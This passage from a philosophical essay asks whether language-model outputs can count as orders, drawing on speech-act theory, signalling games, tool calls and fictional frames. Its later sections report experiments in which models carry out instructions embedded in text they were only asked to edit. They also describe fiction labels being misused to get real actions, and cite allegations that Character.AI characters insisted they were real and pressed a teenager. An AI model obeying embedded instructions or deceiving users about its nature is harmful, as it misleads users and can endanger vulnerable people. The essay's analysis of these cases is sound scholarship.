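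Cousens thinks uptake theories don't avoid the dilemma, because they typically define uptake as recognition of the speaker's intention, and an employee can't recognise an intention that isn't there. He cites McDonald as an example, but her definition is looser. She counts as uptake any interpretation of an utterance as a particular kind of act, and a hearer may arrive at one just by noticing conventional features, such as the subject line "Action required". In that sense, the employee can give uptake to an email that no person wrote.

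The first option may also have fewer drawbacks than it seems to. If a manager did write the email, it is an order even if the employee can't be sure she wrote it. And if she has set up an assistant to send instructions in her name and will stand by them, the staff can treat them as hers. The dilemma is sharpest for messages that nobody authorised, and it is less obvious that we should want people to keep obeying those.

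Cousens's own solution grounds force in the *conversational score*, an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. The score is a running record of a conversation, including what the participants take for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version in which each participant also has a to-do list, and an imperative adds an item to the addressee's list if she accepts it. On Cousens's proposal, an email gets its force from what it adds to the score, not from the sender's intention or the reader's uptake.

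This fits office life quite well, but "if she accepts it" seems close to uptake. To keep the two apart, Cousens needs rules that update the score whatever the reader does. A workplace could have a rule that anything from the manager's account goes on the list, read or unread. It would then have to decide whether the rule covers messages from a model.

### Signals that leave nothing to decide

In 1969 Lewis described a game to explain how signals could acquire meanings by convention. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, sets out the smallest version. A sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses one of two acts. Each act is right for one of the states, and both players score 1 if the receiver chooses the right act and 0 otherwise.

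A lookout on a ship might check whether the pressure in the forward tank is too high and raise a red or a blue flag, while a sailor at the valve opens or shuts it. Either colour could mean that the pressure is too high, so long as both players use the same code. They can find a code by trial and error. In a learning model that Chen describes, each player draws balls from urns to decide what to do, and after every success adds another ball of the kind just drawn. Repeating this can produce a code. Signalling games are attractive for the fourth view mainly because the players needn't intend anything by a flag or recognise anyone's intention.

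Suppose the lookout now raises the red flag whenever the pressure is high, and the sailor opens the valve whenever he sees it. The flag could mean "The pressure is high" or "Open the valve". Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, says signals in these games seem to be hybrids of statements and orders, as Lewis had noted. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls signs that describe and direct at once *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. William Harms, who builds on her work, says such a signal has *primitive content*, because it both tracks the environment and motivates behaviour.

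Lewis distinguished two kinds of signal by who has to deliberate. If the sender just passes on what she sees and the receiver works out what to do, the signal is a *signal-that*, which is like a statement. If the sender works out what to do and the receiver just does it, the signal is a *signal-to*, which is like an order.

Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, treats this as a matter of degree. Vervet monkeys that hear the leopard alarm call usually run up a tree immediately, so he suggests reading that call as an imperative. Those that hear the snake alarm call stand up and look around, and then have to decide for themselves what to do. In a group of chimpanzees in the Taï national park, the alpha male drummed twice on the same tree and the others rested for about an hour. Huttegger finds it hard not to read the drumming as an imperative.

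Huttegger uses "deliberation" to mean any process that takes in information and leads to an output such as a decision. A language model deliberates in this sense, and a valve controller does too, though only minimally. In setting C, nearly all the processing happens before the controller receives the line, so the line is close to a pure signal-to. In setting B, the engineer checks her gauges and considers whether the captain's advice makes sense, so what she receives is closer to a signal-that.

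Franke objects that linguists don't identify imperatives by who deliberated. An order that an officer gives without thinking is still an order, and a cadet may think hard before obeying it. Chen points out that the objection doesn't straightforwardly apply to animal signals, and perhaps not to machine signals either.

Kevin Zollman, whose work Chen also describes, looks at what a signal gives information about. In his game, one sender signals to two receivers who must do different things. Suppose that when a ship leans, the sailor on the low side must shut his valve and the sailor on the high side must open his. The mate could shout "Leaning to port!" to both and let each work out his own part. An eavesdropper would then know which way the ship was leaning, but she couldn't tell what a particular sailor would do unless she knew where he stood. Or the mate could shout "Shut!" to one sailor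 and "Open!" to the other. An eavesdropper who heard only "Open!" would know what that sailor would do, but not which way the ship was leaning.

According to Zollman, a signal is imperative if it carries perfect information about the act but not about the state, and indicative if it is the other way round.

### The captain's line in bits

The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed Lewis's games further and used a measure of this information. The number of bits that a signal carries in favour of an act is:

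log₂ [P(act | signal) / P(act)]

Suppose that before the captain's line appears, there is a 0.5 chance that the receiver will open a valve. The line then affects the three receivers differently:

| Receiver | Chance of opening after the line | Bits in favour of opening |
|---|---|---|
| Program (setting C) | 1 | log₂(1/0.5) = 1 |
| Engineer (setting B) | 0.8 | log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 |
| Story reader (setting A) | 0.5 | log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0 |

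The engineer's 0.68 bit counts only the chance that she opens the valve. The line also lowers the chance that she leaves it shut, from 0.5 to 0.2. The average over both acts, weighted by their new chances, is 0.28 bit. The program's average is still 1 bit, so the gap between the program and the engineer is wider than in the table.

The same formula also measures the information the line carries about a state. Suppose the right thing to do depends on whether the tank has a leak, and the model cannot observe this. The line is then equally likely with or without a leak, so it carries 0 bits about the state. In setting C it also carries perfect information about the act, so it is a perfect imperative by Zollman's test. If a sensor wrote its readings into the log, the line might raise the chance of a leak from 0.5 to 0.9. It would then carry 0.85 bit in favour of a leak and be more of a hybrid.

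This result is a problem for the fourth view, because a tossed coin could pass the same test. If someone wired a coin-tossing machine to the controller, with heads for open and tails for shut, "heads" would carry 1 bit about the act and 0 bits about the leak. But Zollman's sender can see the state of the world, and her signals help both receivers do the right thing. A better account would therefore count a signal as an order only if receivers respond to it because doing so tends to have good results. A model would fail that test if it had no information about the tank, but could pass if it received the sensor's readings.

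The measure also has trouble with disobedience. Suppose an officer's cadets ignore her and are just as likely to leave the room whether or not she tells them to. "Leave the room!" then carries 0 bits of information about whether they leave. But she has still ordered them to leave, at least if they know they are defying her.

### How text becomes a tool call

In a typical system with tools, the developer lists the available tools at the start of the model's input, with each tool's name, description and required inputs. For example, a tool named "open_valve" might need the name of a valve. The model then generates text as usual. When the output contains a tool call, in a fixed format that post-training has made likely, the harness reads the call and checks that the tool exists and that the inputs are the right type. Some harnesses require a person's approval at this point. The harness then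 runs the tool, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue.

If the model writes "forwrad" instead of "forward", the harness returns an error and the model usually tries again. It would be odd to call the error a refusal.

The fixed format works rather like the imperative mood in English. Chen devised a game in which signals have two parts. One part indicates a state of affairs, and the other marks whether the receiver can act on that alone or must check something else first. Chen compares this with the difference between "Close the door" and "The door is closed". In simulations, about a third of the fully successful codes that players learned kept the two parts separate. A tool call has a similar marker, which marks what follows as something for the harness to act on. Chen accepts that one could read the markers in the game as further descriptions of the world, which would make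 all the signals statements.

A tool call has a conventional format, which makes it more than a mere trigger like the branch that fell on the fire bell. A key opens a lock because of its shape, but "open_valve" opens a valve only because a programmer set it up that way, and another name would have worked as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan holds that a pattern is a *natural convention* if it spreads by the weight of precedent. Programmers tend to copy tool formats from earlier programs, so tool calls are probably conventional in this sense.

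An order requires more than a convention, though. According to Kukla, a legitimate order puts its recipient under an obligation, and a valve controller can't have obligations. If it jams, a mechanic repairs it, and nobody expects an excuse from it. The game theorists' category is also very broad. Huttegger mentions signalling systems among micro-organisms, but few people would say that bacteria give orders. A tool call can therefore be a signal-to without being the kind of order an officer gives a cadet.

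### When the receiver can refuse

The receiver can also be another language model. In many current systems, one model divides up a task and writes instructions for others, such as "Check the forward tank, and open the valve if the pressure is above 3 bar." The harness copies the instruction into the second model's input, often where a user's message would go. The second model may then call the tool, or it may reply that it won't open the valve because the log shows a diver working next to the outlet.

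An order is supposed to take away the option of refusing, so it makes sense only for a receiver that has that option. The second model at least produces refusals, and these depend on what the instruction says. Its behaviour can also indicate how it has taken the instruction. Celia's workers ignored her without giving an excuse, which showed that they had heard a request. If the second model reports back and gives a reason whenever it doesn't comply, it is treating the instruction much as a conscientious employee treats an order. A model that gives the instruction no more weight than a sentence on a web page is treating it as information.

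The two versions of the fourth view differ on such a model. Suppose it opens the valve in eight cases out of ten. By Skyrms's measure, the instruction carries 0.68 bit in favour of opening, the same as for the engineer, so refusals make the instruction less of an imperative. On Kukla's account, by contrast, an order requires a receiver that could refuse but treats itself as bound.

The third view's doubts also apply to the receiving model. If a model that predicts an order doesn't give one by doing so, a model that predicts a refusal may not be refusing anything. The second model's compliance is weak evidence of the first model's authority, because developers trained the second model to follow text in that position, whoever or whatever wrote it. If anyone has authority over the valve, it is the person or company that set the system up and gave the first model its task.

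### The parrot and the misheard remark

If a captain's parrot squawks "Fire!" and the gun crew fires, the crew has taken the word as an order and acted on it, but most people would say that nobody gave one. This case is awkward for the fourth view, especially because critics have called language models "stochastic parrots".

One reply uses Austin's requirement that the right person carry out the procedure. A parrot has no rank, so its "Fire!" is void as an order, like the passer-by's attempt to name a ship. This requirement excludes the parrot, but it also excludes any model that nobody has given a place in the chain of command.

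A second reply is that the crew were mistaken about who had spoken. Once they see the parrot, they will say they only thought it was an order, whereas Celia's workers know who is speaking. So perhaps uptake counts only if it would continue after people learned where the words came from. Drivers stop at a red light because the law requires them to, although they know that a machine controls it. Staff might follow a scheduling program in the same way, probably because their employer requires it. The engineer in setting B already knows that the reply she received came from a model, and if she still takes it as an order, it is hard to say whose authority she is accepting.

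The second difficult case is a misheard remark. The captain is telling the cook about the crew of another ship and says, "In a storm they open the forward valve." Because of the wind, the mate hears only the last four words and opens the valve. If the hearer's interpretation always determines an utterance's force, the captain has given an order without knowing it.

McDonald describes a weaker version of the constitution theory that avoids this, in which a hearer can turn an utterance only into something that resembles what the speaker was attempting. For example, a hearer could turn an attempted order into a request, but not an attempted greeting into a declaration of war. The captain was chatting to the cook, so the mate can't turn his remark into an order. This version is more plausible but much less useful for the fourth view, because it requires the speaker to have attempted an act. If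 a language model attempts nothing, the hearer has nothing to reinterpret.

Another reply is to count the uptake of other hearers too. *Whose Uptake Matters?* is about sexual refusal, where the constitution theory seems to imply that a man can turn a woman's "no" into consent by hearing it that way. The paper argues that the uptake of other members of the community also matters and can override the addressee's. (It accepts that the man's uptake can sometimes make the "no" an act of consent, but holds that we can still judge that he committed rape.) On the ship, the cook heard the whole sentence and can confirm that it wasn't an order. An engineer alone with a chatbot has no other hearer to ask, and the wider community hasn't yet agreed on how to take what chatbots produce.

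McDonald's collaboration theory leads to the most natural conclusion about the mate's case. If the captain says "I never told you to do that," there was no order, but if he says "Good, leave it open," he has arguably adopted the mate's reading. A user whose model has acted on an instruction she never gave is in the captain's position, and she too can disown the instruction if she finds out about it.

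## Orders inside stories inside tasks

When a captain tells the cook "In a storm they open the forward valve", the last four words would be an order on their own, but he gives no order because they are part of a sentence about another ship. The orders in a language model's output are also usually part of something longer, such as a quotation, a story or a task that somebody has set. The question of whether an order keeps its force in such a context is a version of an older question about statements.

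### Force inside a longer sentence

A woman who says "If it rains, the streets get wet" hasn't claimed that it is raining. If she then says "It's raining", she has claimed it, and she can conclude that the streets are getting wet. The conclusion follows only if the words about rain have the same content both times, so the same content can occur with or without the force of an assertion. Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach point, after the logician Gottlob Frege and the philosopher Peter Geach. Schmitz and Mras, in their *Introduction* to a volume on force and content, quote Geach's 1965 version, "a proposition may occur in discourse now asserted, now unasserted", and still be recognisably the same. They add that an actor on stage doesn't usually assert anything either.

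Frege concluded that content has no force of its own and that a speaker adds force in a separate act. Peter Hanks argues instead that nothing can be true or false unless it involves taking a position on how things are, so a claim must have force from the start. On his view, the sentence around an "if" clause cancels the clause's force. Hanks (2019) applies the idea to "or". Someone who says that the pump has failed or the tank is leaking hasn't committed herself to the claim that the pump has failed, though on his theory she has still described the pump as failed.

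Critics have asked what remains when a context cancels force. Hanks thinks force makes "Frank closed the door" a claim rather than a list (Frank, closing, door). If the context cancels that force, only the list should remain. If more than the list remains, it is hard to see how it differs from Frege's content without force. Hanks has replied that "cancellation" is misleading, because such contexts add something and remove nothing. *Grasping a Proposition and Cancellation* (2023) argues that one of the critics, Indrek Reiland, also needs a notion of cancellation in his own theory.

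François Recanati's version is the most useful for orders. Following Richard Hare, he divides force into two kinds, which Hare called *tropic* and *neustic*. Tropic force makes "close the door" recognisably imperative in "If it rains, close the door!" and "the streets get wet" recognisably a statement in "If it rains, the streets get wet." Neustic force is the speaker's actual commitment, and neither half of either sentence has it. Someone who mockingly repeats another person's words likewise indicates a speech act without performing it.

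Suppose a captain says, "If the pressure passes 3 bar, open the forward valve." The order is the whole conditional, not just its second half, so a mate who leaves the valve shut at 2 bar has not disobeyed. Told to "open the forward valve or start the pump", the mate may likewise leave the valve shut if he starts the pump. A passenger who reports, "The captain said, 'Open the forward valve,'" gives no order, not even a conditional one. The quoted words are still imperative, and it is still clear what would count as carrying them out. Hanks calls what counts as carrying out an order its *fulfilment conditions*, which correspond to the truth conditions of a statement.

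When a model produces a bare "Open the forward valve," Frege's and Hanks's accounts seem to put the burden of proof in different places. On Frege's account, the line is only content until someone adds force, so anyone who calls it an order has to find the act that added it. On Hanks's account, the line looks like an order unless something cancels its force. But Hanks is writing about acts that people perform in thought and speech. If nobody has performed one, there is no force to cancel, so his theory is no reply to someone who holds the third view. Frege and Hanks agree that a person who produces the line inside a quotation or a story isn't giving that order.

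### One line inside four frames

A *frame* is a layer, such as a story, a quotation or an exercise, within which people understand an utterance. Suppose a user asks a model to write a scene in which a ship's captain rehearses a play, and his character, a mutineer, shouts "Open the forward valve." The model writes the scene. From the outside in, the frames are:

| Frame | Speaker | Addressee | What the speaker does |
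|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The user | The model | Asks for a scene |
| Scene | The narrator | The reader | Describes a rehearsal that never took place |
| Rehearsal | The captain | The sailors in the cast | Practises a line |
| Play | The mutineer | A sailor at the valve | Orders him to open it |

Only the mutineer orders anyone to open a valve, and he is a character in a play within a story. The captain has the rank to give such an order, but he is rehearsing his lines. Green points out in *Assertion and Convention* that rehearsing one's lines, like testing a microphone, is an utterance act without an illocutionary act. If a sailor in the cast ran off and opened a real valve, the captain would be horrified. The narrator at most invites the reader to imagine all this.

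The only actual directive is the user's request for a scene. We can test this by asking who has failed to do as they were told when a directive is ignored. If no real valve is opened, only the sailor in the play could have disobeyed, whereas if the model writes a soup recipe, the user hasn't got what she asked for. The request also clearly comes from a real person who wants a scene and is trying to get one.

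The grammar of the exchange can suggest the opposite. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) classified 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. They treat prompts as directives, and found that users had moved towards indirect, implicit and fragmentary wording, with fewer markers of politeness. The user in this example might type only "captain rehearsing mutiny play, short scene, he yells open the forward valve". Her request is the verbless phrase "short scene", and the only imperative in the message is the mutineer's line.

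The frames could be read as unspoken words in front of the line, as David Lewis proposed for statements about fiction. On his view, "Holmes liked to show off" is short for "In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes liked to show off." Eagle argues against this view in *Telling Tales*. In his example, a student begins by repeating a sentence from Thomas Pynchon's *Mason & Dixon* about how Mason came to admire Dixon's bravery. She might go on to recite more of the novel, criticise it, or discuss bravery as a virtue. Eagle finds it implausible that her later remarks change the content of what she has already said.

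Orders give another reason to reject the idea that the frames are unspoken words. "In the play, the mutineer orders a sailor to open the valve" is a statement, so the captain can't rehearse his part by shouting it. The frames come from how people are using the line, so a program that copies "Open the forward valve" out of the scene and passes it to a valve controller doesn't pass on the frames.

### Removing the frames

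If we first remove the rehearsal, the captain performs the play before an audience. He now pretends to give the order, in Searle's sense, whereas before he was only practising. The mutineer's order and the user's request stay the same.

Without the play, the captain is on deck in the scene, the pressure is rising, and he shouts "Open the forward valve" at a sailor. Within the story this is a real order from a man with recognised authority, whereas a mutineer would have to rely on force, like Searle's robber with the gun. A sailor who ignores the captain has disobeyed him. The user's position is still the same, because she asked for a scene and got one.

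The user's own instruction to the model changes only when the scene is also removed. Her message is then just "Open the forward valve", and she is telling the model to open it. If the model has a tool for this, it can comply. If it doesn't, her order fails Searle's preparatory condition that the hearer be able to do what the speaker wants.

Suppose instead that the model outputs the line without a frame. The user types, "The pressure's up. What now?" and the model replies, "Open the forward valve." The line can no longer be a captain's or a mutineer's order, so it is again an open question whether the model has ordered or advised the user. The four views disagree about this reply, though they largely agree about the line in the scene. The exception is that on the fourth view, a program or a person might still take the line out of the scene and act on it.

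If there is no chat either, and a base model starts from a blank page and writes "Open the forward valve", nobody has asked for anything, so there is no actual directive unless the model has somehow given one.

A frame can also stay in place while somebody exploits it. Green imagines a man rehearsing Big Jule's line in *Guys and Dolls* about having been to a prayer meeting. The man knows that someone eavesdropping from the closet will believe he really went, and out of spite he wants this to happen. Green denies that the man has asserted that he went, because he hasn't made his intention *overt*, meaning that he hasn't tried to make it evident. Similarly, the captain might know that a stoker outside the door will mistake his rehearsal for a real order, and hope that the stoker opens the valve. The captain has then tricked the stoker, but he hasn't given him an order.

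### The actor and the fire

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that ordinary speech could have no conventional sign that speakers used only when they were in earnest. Frege's logical notation has something like such a sign, a stroke that marks a sentence as asserted. Banno, a contributor to The Philosophy Forum, retells Davidson's example. An actor shouts "Fire, fire! See the smoke!" because the script requires it. Then a real fire breaks out, and he wants to warn the audience. Adding a sign of seriousness wouldn't help him, because the character is serious too, and if there were such a sign, the playwright would already have put it in the script.

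Davidson's argument also applies to orders. The mutineer can shout, "Open the forward valve, and this is a real order!" and it is still a line in a play. An actor can also say "I hereby order you" without giving an order. Green reports a related argument, which Davidson made in 1979, that deliberately uttering the right sentence is not enough to make an assertion. Someone who says "That was brilliant" to a friend who has just spilled lighter fluid over the last of their food hasn't asserted that it was brilliant.

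Conventions may still be useful even if this argument is right. In a theatre, the audience knows by convention that a stage, a curtain and a printed programme mean the people in front of them are acting. Perhaps, then, people should take speech as serious unless something marks it as fiction. Under that rule, the label "this is fiction" could settle how to take the speech, which no sign of earnestness can do.

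But people can misuse the label in the same way. A character in a play can announce that it is only a play, and a blackmailer can write "a short story" at the top of his letter. Searle's horizontal conventions don't solve this problem, since on his account nothing in the wording shows whether a writer has invoked them. A label is evidence of what its writer is doing, and how good that evidence is depends on who wrote it. The label on a novel's cover is good evidence because a publisher put it there and expects readers to rely on it, whereas the reader of a prompt knows only that somebody typed the label.

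A label that correctly marks a command as fiction describes only the text, so a carelessly written program may still carry the command out. A label may also be false, as when someone tells a model that its task is an exercise but the targets are real.

The markers that a harness puts around each turn seem to be an exception to Davidson's argument, which assumes that an actor can use any sign that a sincere speaker can use. In a well-built system, a user can't produce these markers by typing. But the markers show only where a text came from, and only if the harness labelled the turn correctly. They don't show whether anyone means the text, since a user can paste a whole play into her turn.

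### Can models tell whose order it is?

A person who reads the request for a scene can easily see that the model should write the scene, not look for a valve. Several experiments have tested whether models make the same distinction.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, tested six models on 2,000 tasks. Each task was to rewrite, proofread, translate or change the style of a text that itself contained a question or an instruction, such as a maths problem, a request for computer code, or a passage ending in a question. The prompt labelled the task "Instruction" and the text "Input". GPT-4o, one of the six, also judged whether each answer had done the task. On average, the models succeeded with 74 per cent of the maths problems and 61 per cent of the requests for code, but with only 5 per cent of the passages ending in a question.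 In most of the failures on those passages, the model answered the question. In one other case, GPT-4o was told to proofread a request for a date-formatting function and wrote the function instead.

These results don't show that questions distract models from a task more than commands do. The maths problems were questions too, and the passages were much longer than the other texts. When Hwang and colleagues varied the length of the passages in the translation task, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 31 per cent at about 360 tokens to 2 per cent at about 3,000. They also told Llama 3.1 70B to treat any instruction or question in the input as text. This raised its success rate at translating the passages from 0 to 13 per cent but made no difference to how well it handled the requests for code. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

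The experiment also counts against the fourth view, that an instruction becomes an order whenever something takes it as one and acts on it. On that view, GPT-4o was following an order when it wrote the function. But people regard this as a mistake, because the model's only directive was to proofread. They would say the same of a human proofreader who started carrying out the instructions in a manual she was supposed to correct. A defender of the fourth view could answer that the user's reading counts for more than the model's, but then the model's response isn't what makes something an order.

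To know who an order is for, a reader has to work out who "you" refers to, even in imperatives, which usually leave the word out. If someone tells you, "The mate told the cook that you should open the valve," you are the one who should open it. If she says, "The mate told the cook, 'You should open the valve,'" the cook should. *Un-considering Contextual Information* (Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on 1,600 multiple-choice questions of this kind, covering "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". Each sentence appeared with and without quotation marks, after background that suggested either the right or the wrong reading. Without quotation marks, the models interpreted "I" correctly 99 per cent of the time. They did worse on "you", where they tended to follow the background rather than the grammar, and quotation marks lowered their accuracy further. The questions tested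 interpretation only, so they don't show whether a model would act on someone else's order.

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) compares pairs of prompts in which similar wording is an instruction from the user in one prompt and quoted or embedded material in the other. Pairs are informative because a model that obeys everything, or nothing, would still get one prompt in each pair right. In Reynolds's pilot, 36 of 54 outputs were full successes, but the model handled both prompts correctly in only 12 of 24 pairs. The pilot used 18 test items, all of which he wrote and labelled himself, so it is a trial of the method and not a measurement of how well models perform.

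Reynolds also distinguishes which source is entitled to direct an action from which part of the text actually changes what the model does. A quoted order can change a model's behaviour without being entitled to, and a user's order can fail to change it. Counting what a model acts on therefore shows only what affects its behaviour, not which source is entitled to direct it.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat the user's own words as part of the text she has given them. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, tested this on 20 models, including some much more recent ones. In each of 300 examples, the user asks for an edit, pastes in a text, and types a casual remark underneath. In one example the remark was "I barely slept last night", and DeepSeek V4 Pro added "After a sleepless night" to the edited text. Panthi and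 colleagues counted an error when the remark's content appeared in the edited text but not in the edit the same model made without the remark. When the remark was on the line after the pasted text, error rates ranged from 7.7 to 66.7 per cent.

They then varied how the prompt separated the remark from the text. For three of the strongest models in the test, the error rates in per cent were:

| Separation | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
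|---|---|---|---|
| New line | 19.0 | 32.0 | 29.3 |
| Blank line | 21.0 | 36.7 | 32.3 |
| Markers around the text | 2.0 | 11.7 | 3.0 |
| Markers, and an instruction to leave out anything outside them | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The markers significantly reduced errors in 19 of the 20 models. Like Davidson's imagined sign, they are not a guarantee, but they were good evidence here because nobody in the experiment had a reason to misuse them. With the added instruction, one of the smaller models still made the error 12 per cent of the time.

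Errors were more common when the remark suited the text, such as a programmer's comment typed below some code. Claude Opus 4.8 treated these remarks as part of the text in 56 per cent of cases when only a new line separated the two. These remarks also differed in meaning from the casual ones, so the better fit may not fully explain the errors. None of the remarks was a request, so the experiment isn't a direct test of orders. But a model that can't tell where a pasted story ends will also have trouble telling whether an order just after it comes from a character or from the user.

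It isn't clear what happens inside a model when it gets this right. *Speaking of Language* (2026) lists two relevant questions for future research: how well models distinguish using words from mentioning them, and whether the distinction shows up in their internal representations.

Software can supply some of the missing boundaries. Panthi and colleagues note that since September 2026, Claude Code, a programming assistant, has marked longer pastes in its VS Code chat box so that the model can tell them from typed text. The threshold is 800 characters or two line breaks, which would leave a third of their examples unmarked. If a user writes the request, the story and her own remark elsewhere and pastes them in together, the software has no record of where the story ends.

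## When nobody treats the output as fiction

A fictional frame around an order matters only if the producer or the recipient of the text treats it as fiction. A novelist and her reader normally agree that a mutiny scene is fiction, but a stoker who overhears actors rehearsing one may take an order as real and run to the valve. Much of what chat assistants produce, such as "Restart the router", isn't fiction for anyone.

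### Two questions about one line

The producing side includes the model, the company that offers it and anyone who wrote its instructions. A defender of the third view will object that a model doesn't treat text as anything, so the test for the model can instead be whether the rest of its output, including any reasoning it writes out, continues a story or deals with actual routers and valves. The receiving side is whoever or whatever gets the line. A valve controller can't treat anything as fiction, so in setting C the receiving side never does.

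The four views then give these answers:

| Producing side treats it as fiction | Receiving side treats it as fiction | First view (prediction) | Second view (pretence) | Third view (nobody there) | Fourth view (uptake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Predicts a character's order | Pretended order | No order, and no pretence by the model | No order outside the story |
| Yes | No | Prediction that the receiver mistakes for an order | Still a pretended order | No order, only a mistake | Order, if the receiver takes it as one |
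| No | Yes | Prediction | Not a pretended order | No order | No order outside the story |
| No | No | Prediction | Not a pretended order | No order | Order, if the receiver takes it as one |

If a model continues a ship's log as a story and the engineer opens her valve because the captain orders it, only the side that produced the order treats it as fiction. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a user is writing a sea story with an assistant and mentions that her kitchen smells of gas. The assistant drops the story and replies "Leave the house now", but she takes this for the captain's next line and types the mate's answer. Davidson's actor has the same problem when the theatre really catches fire and the audience takes his warning as part of the play.

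The second view's answer depends only on the producing side, because Searle thinks the author's intention decides whether a text is fiction. The fourth view's answer depends only on the receiving side. On the first and third views it makes no difference what either side thinks, since the program drew the words in the same way. (The third view still allows a person to give an order *through* a model.)

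### What an order changes

Neither side treats "Restart the router" as fiction, clearly enough. The company offers an assistant, the instructions tell the model to help, and the user's connection is down. Nobody has invoked the conventions that suspend a speaker's usual commitments, so on Searle's terms the line can't be a pretended order. A defender of the second view might say that the assistant is a role, but the call centre worker with her script also has a role, and she isn't pretending.

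Three possibilities remain. The line could be a real order, or it could be an utterance without force, like a promise mumbled in sleep. Or it might have the effect of an order without being one, as a scarecrow keeps birds away although nobody is guarding the field.

One way to choose between them is to look at what an order changes. Suppose an officer tells a cadet at eleven to be in the yard at noon.

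1. The cadet now has a reason to be in the yard, and he has it because she told him to.
2. If he stays in bed, he disobeys her. Without the order, he would only have been lazy.
3. She can call it off, and then that reason is gone.
4. If the yard turns out to be under water, he can say who sent him there, and she has to answer for it.

Advice does much less than an order. A doctor who says "Rest that ankle" points to a reason that already existed, the condition of the ankle. A patient who goes running is unwise but hasn't disobeyed her. If she withdraws the advice because she was looking at someone else's X-ray, the patient loses some evidence about the ankle, but the ankle itself hasn't changed. She is still answerable for bad advice, so answerability alone doesn't distinguish an order from advice.

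By these tests, "Restart the router" isn't an order. If the user has a reason to restart it, the reason is that restarting often fixes routers. She can decline without disobeying anyone. If she mentions that a neighbour's connection is down too, the assistant might withdraw the suggestion. That would change her evidence about whether restarting will help, but it wouldn't release her from an obligation.

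It is harder to say whether the line is real advice or an utterance without force that happens to be useful. If the user asks "Why?", she will probably get an answer about routers, which she couldn't get from words that ants had made in sand. A defender of the third view can reply that the answer is only more text of the same kind. The four tests don't settle this, because a person can learn from a printed manual, or even a table of common faults, without an adviser present. The difference matters if following the line ruins the router and the user wants to know who is responsible.

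An assistant's line can pass all four tests when an institution requires people to follow it. Suppose a bus company uses a model to write the day's assignments and tells its drivers to follow them. When a driver reads "Take the 9.15 to the harbour," she has a reason to take that bus, and she disobeys if she goes home. The depot manager can change the assignment, and the company has to answer for it if the harbour road is closed. The driver is under a real order from the company. If the company drops its rule but the model keeps producing the same messages, the drivers can ignore them. Neither side treats the messages as fiction before or after the change, so the absence of fiction is not enough to make a message an order.

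The valve controller in setting C can't disobey at all, so if no person gave the order, the line there only works as one.

### Messages about going to bed

In May 2026, users of Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant, complained that it kept telling them to go to bed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found that hundreds of people had reported this on Reddit over months. Some of the messages were as short as "get some rest". Claude told one user, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight". Another user complained that it often did this at about 8:30 in the morning and suggested continuing "in the morning". Some users found the messages thoughtful and others annoying.

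Anthropic did not immediately answer the reporter's questions, but Sam McAllister, who works there, wrote on X that the behaviour was a "bit of a character tic" that the company knew about and hoped to fix in future models. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, thought the model might be repeating a phrase from similar situations in its training text. Leo Derikiants, who runs an AI research lab, suggested that hidden instructions might be responsible, or that the model was winding up conversations as they neared the limit of how much text it can process. He said only further research by Anthropic could settle the matter.

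Neither side seems to have treated these messages as part of a story. Their wording is also about as close to an order as a chat assistant's gets, since a parent might well count the times she has said "go to sleep". But a parent's order gives a child a reason to go to bed even if he isn't tired, and he disobeys her if he stays up. Claude's messages gave users no such reason. A patient whose nurse mistakenly sent him to bed at half past eight in the morning would have to ask her to take the order back, while a user who got the same message from Claude could keep typing. Fixing the behaviour wouldn't be withdrawing an order either, because withdrawing an order tells people they may now stay up, and Claude's users never needed permission.

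Choosing between advice and a verbal habit is harder, because the same words can be both. A grandmother may tell everyone who leaves her house to put on a coat. In July, her visitors will attribute the remark to habit, because she would have said it whatever the weather. But in January it is advice, even if she says it without thinking and learned the phrase from her own mother. So even if Liphardt's explanation is correct, it doesn't show that the messages weren't advice.

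"Get some rest" is reasonable advice at midnight to somebody who has mentioned an early start, but not at half past eight in the morning. If the message appears whatever the hour, "tic" is a good word for it. The reports support this explanation, but they are probably a skewed sample, because a user who gets a sensible reminder at midnight has little reason to post about it. We therefore don't know how often the timing was wrong.

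### Requests from a fictional character

The two sides can also disagree about whether a conversation is fiction. Character.AI is an app on which users chat with characters, many of them from films and television. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, and Google over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had used the app for months, mainly to talk to characters from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. At that stage a court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the court had not tested Garcia's.

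The ruling quotes several requests that a character made to the boy. In one conversation, the character asked him to stay faithful to her and not to entertain the romantic interests of other women. In the last conversation, the character asked him to come home to her.

The boy could actually do what the character asked, by turning away from girls at his school, whereas a reader of sea stories has no valve to open. So a request made inside a story can concern the user's own life.

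The defendants compared the characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games. When such a figure tells a player to fetch a sword, both the maker and the player treat this as part of the game. Garcia alleged that her son thought the character was real and that many characters, when asked, insisted that they were real people. Some of the evidence about what he believed is mixed. He used invented names in these chats, as people do in role-play, though a person can role-play and still believe that someone real is playing the other character. He also wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with the character and that they both became depressed when apart.

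A notice that the characters are made up may not convince every user, because a character can deny it in the next line and a 14-year-old may believe the character.

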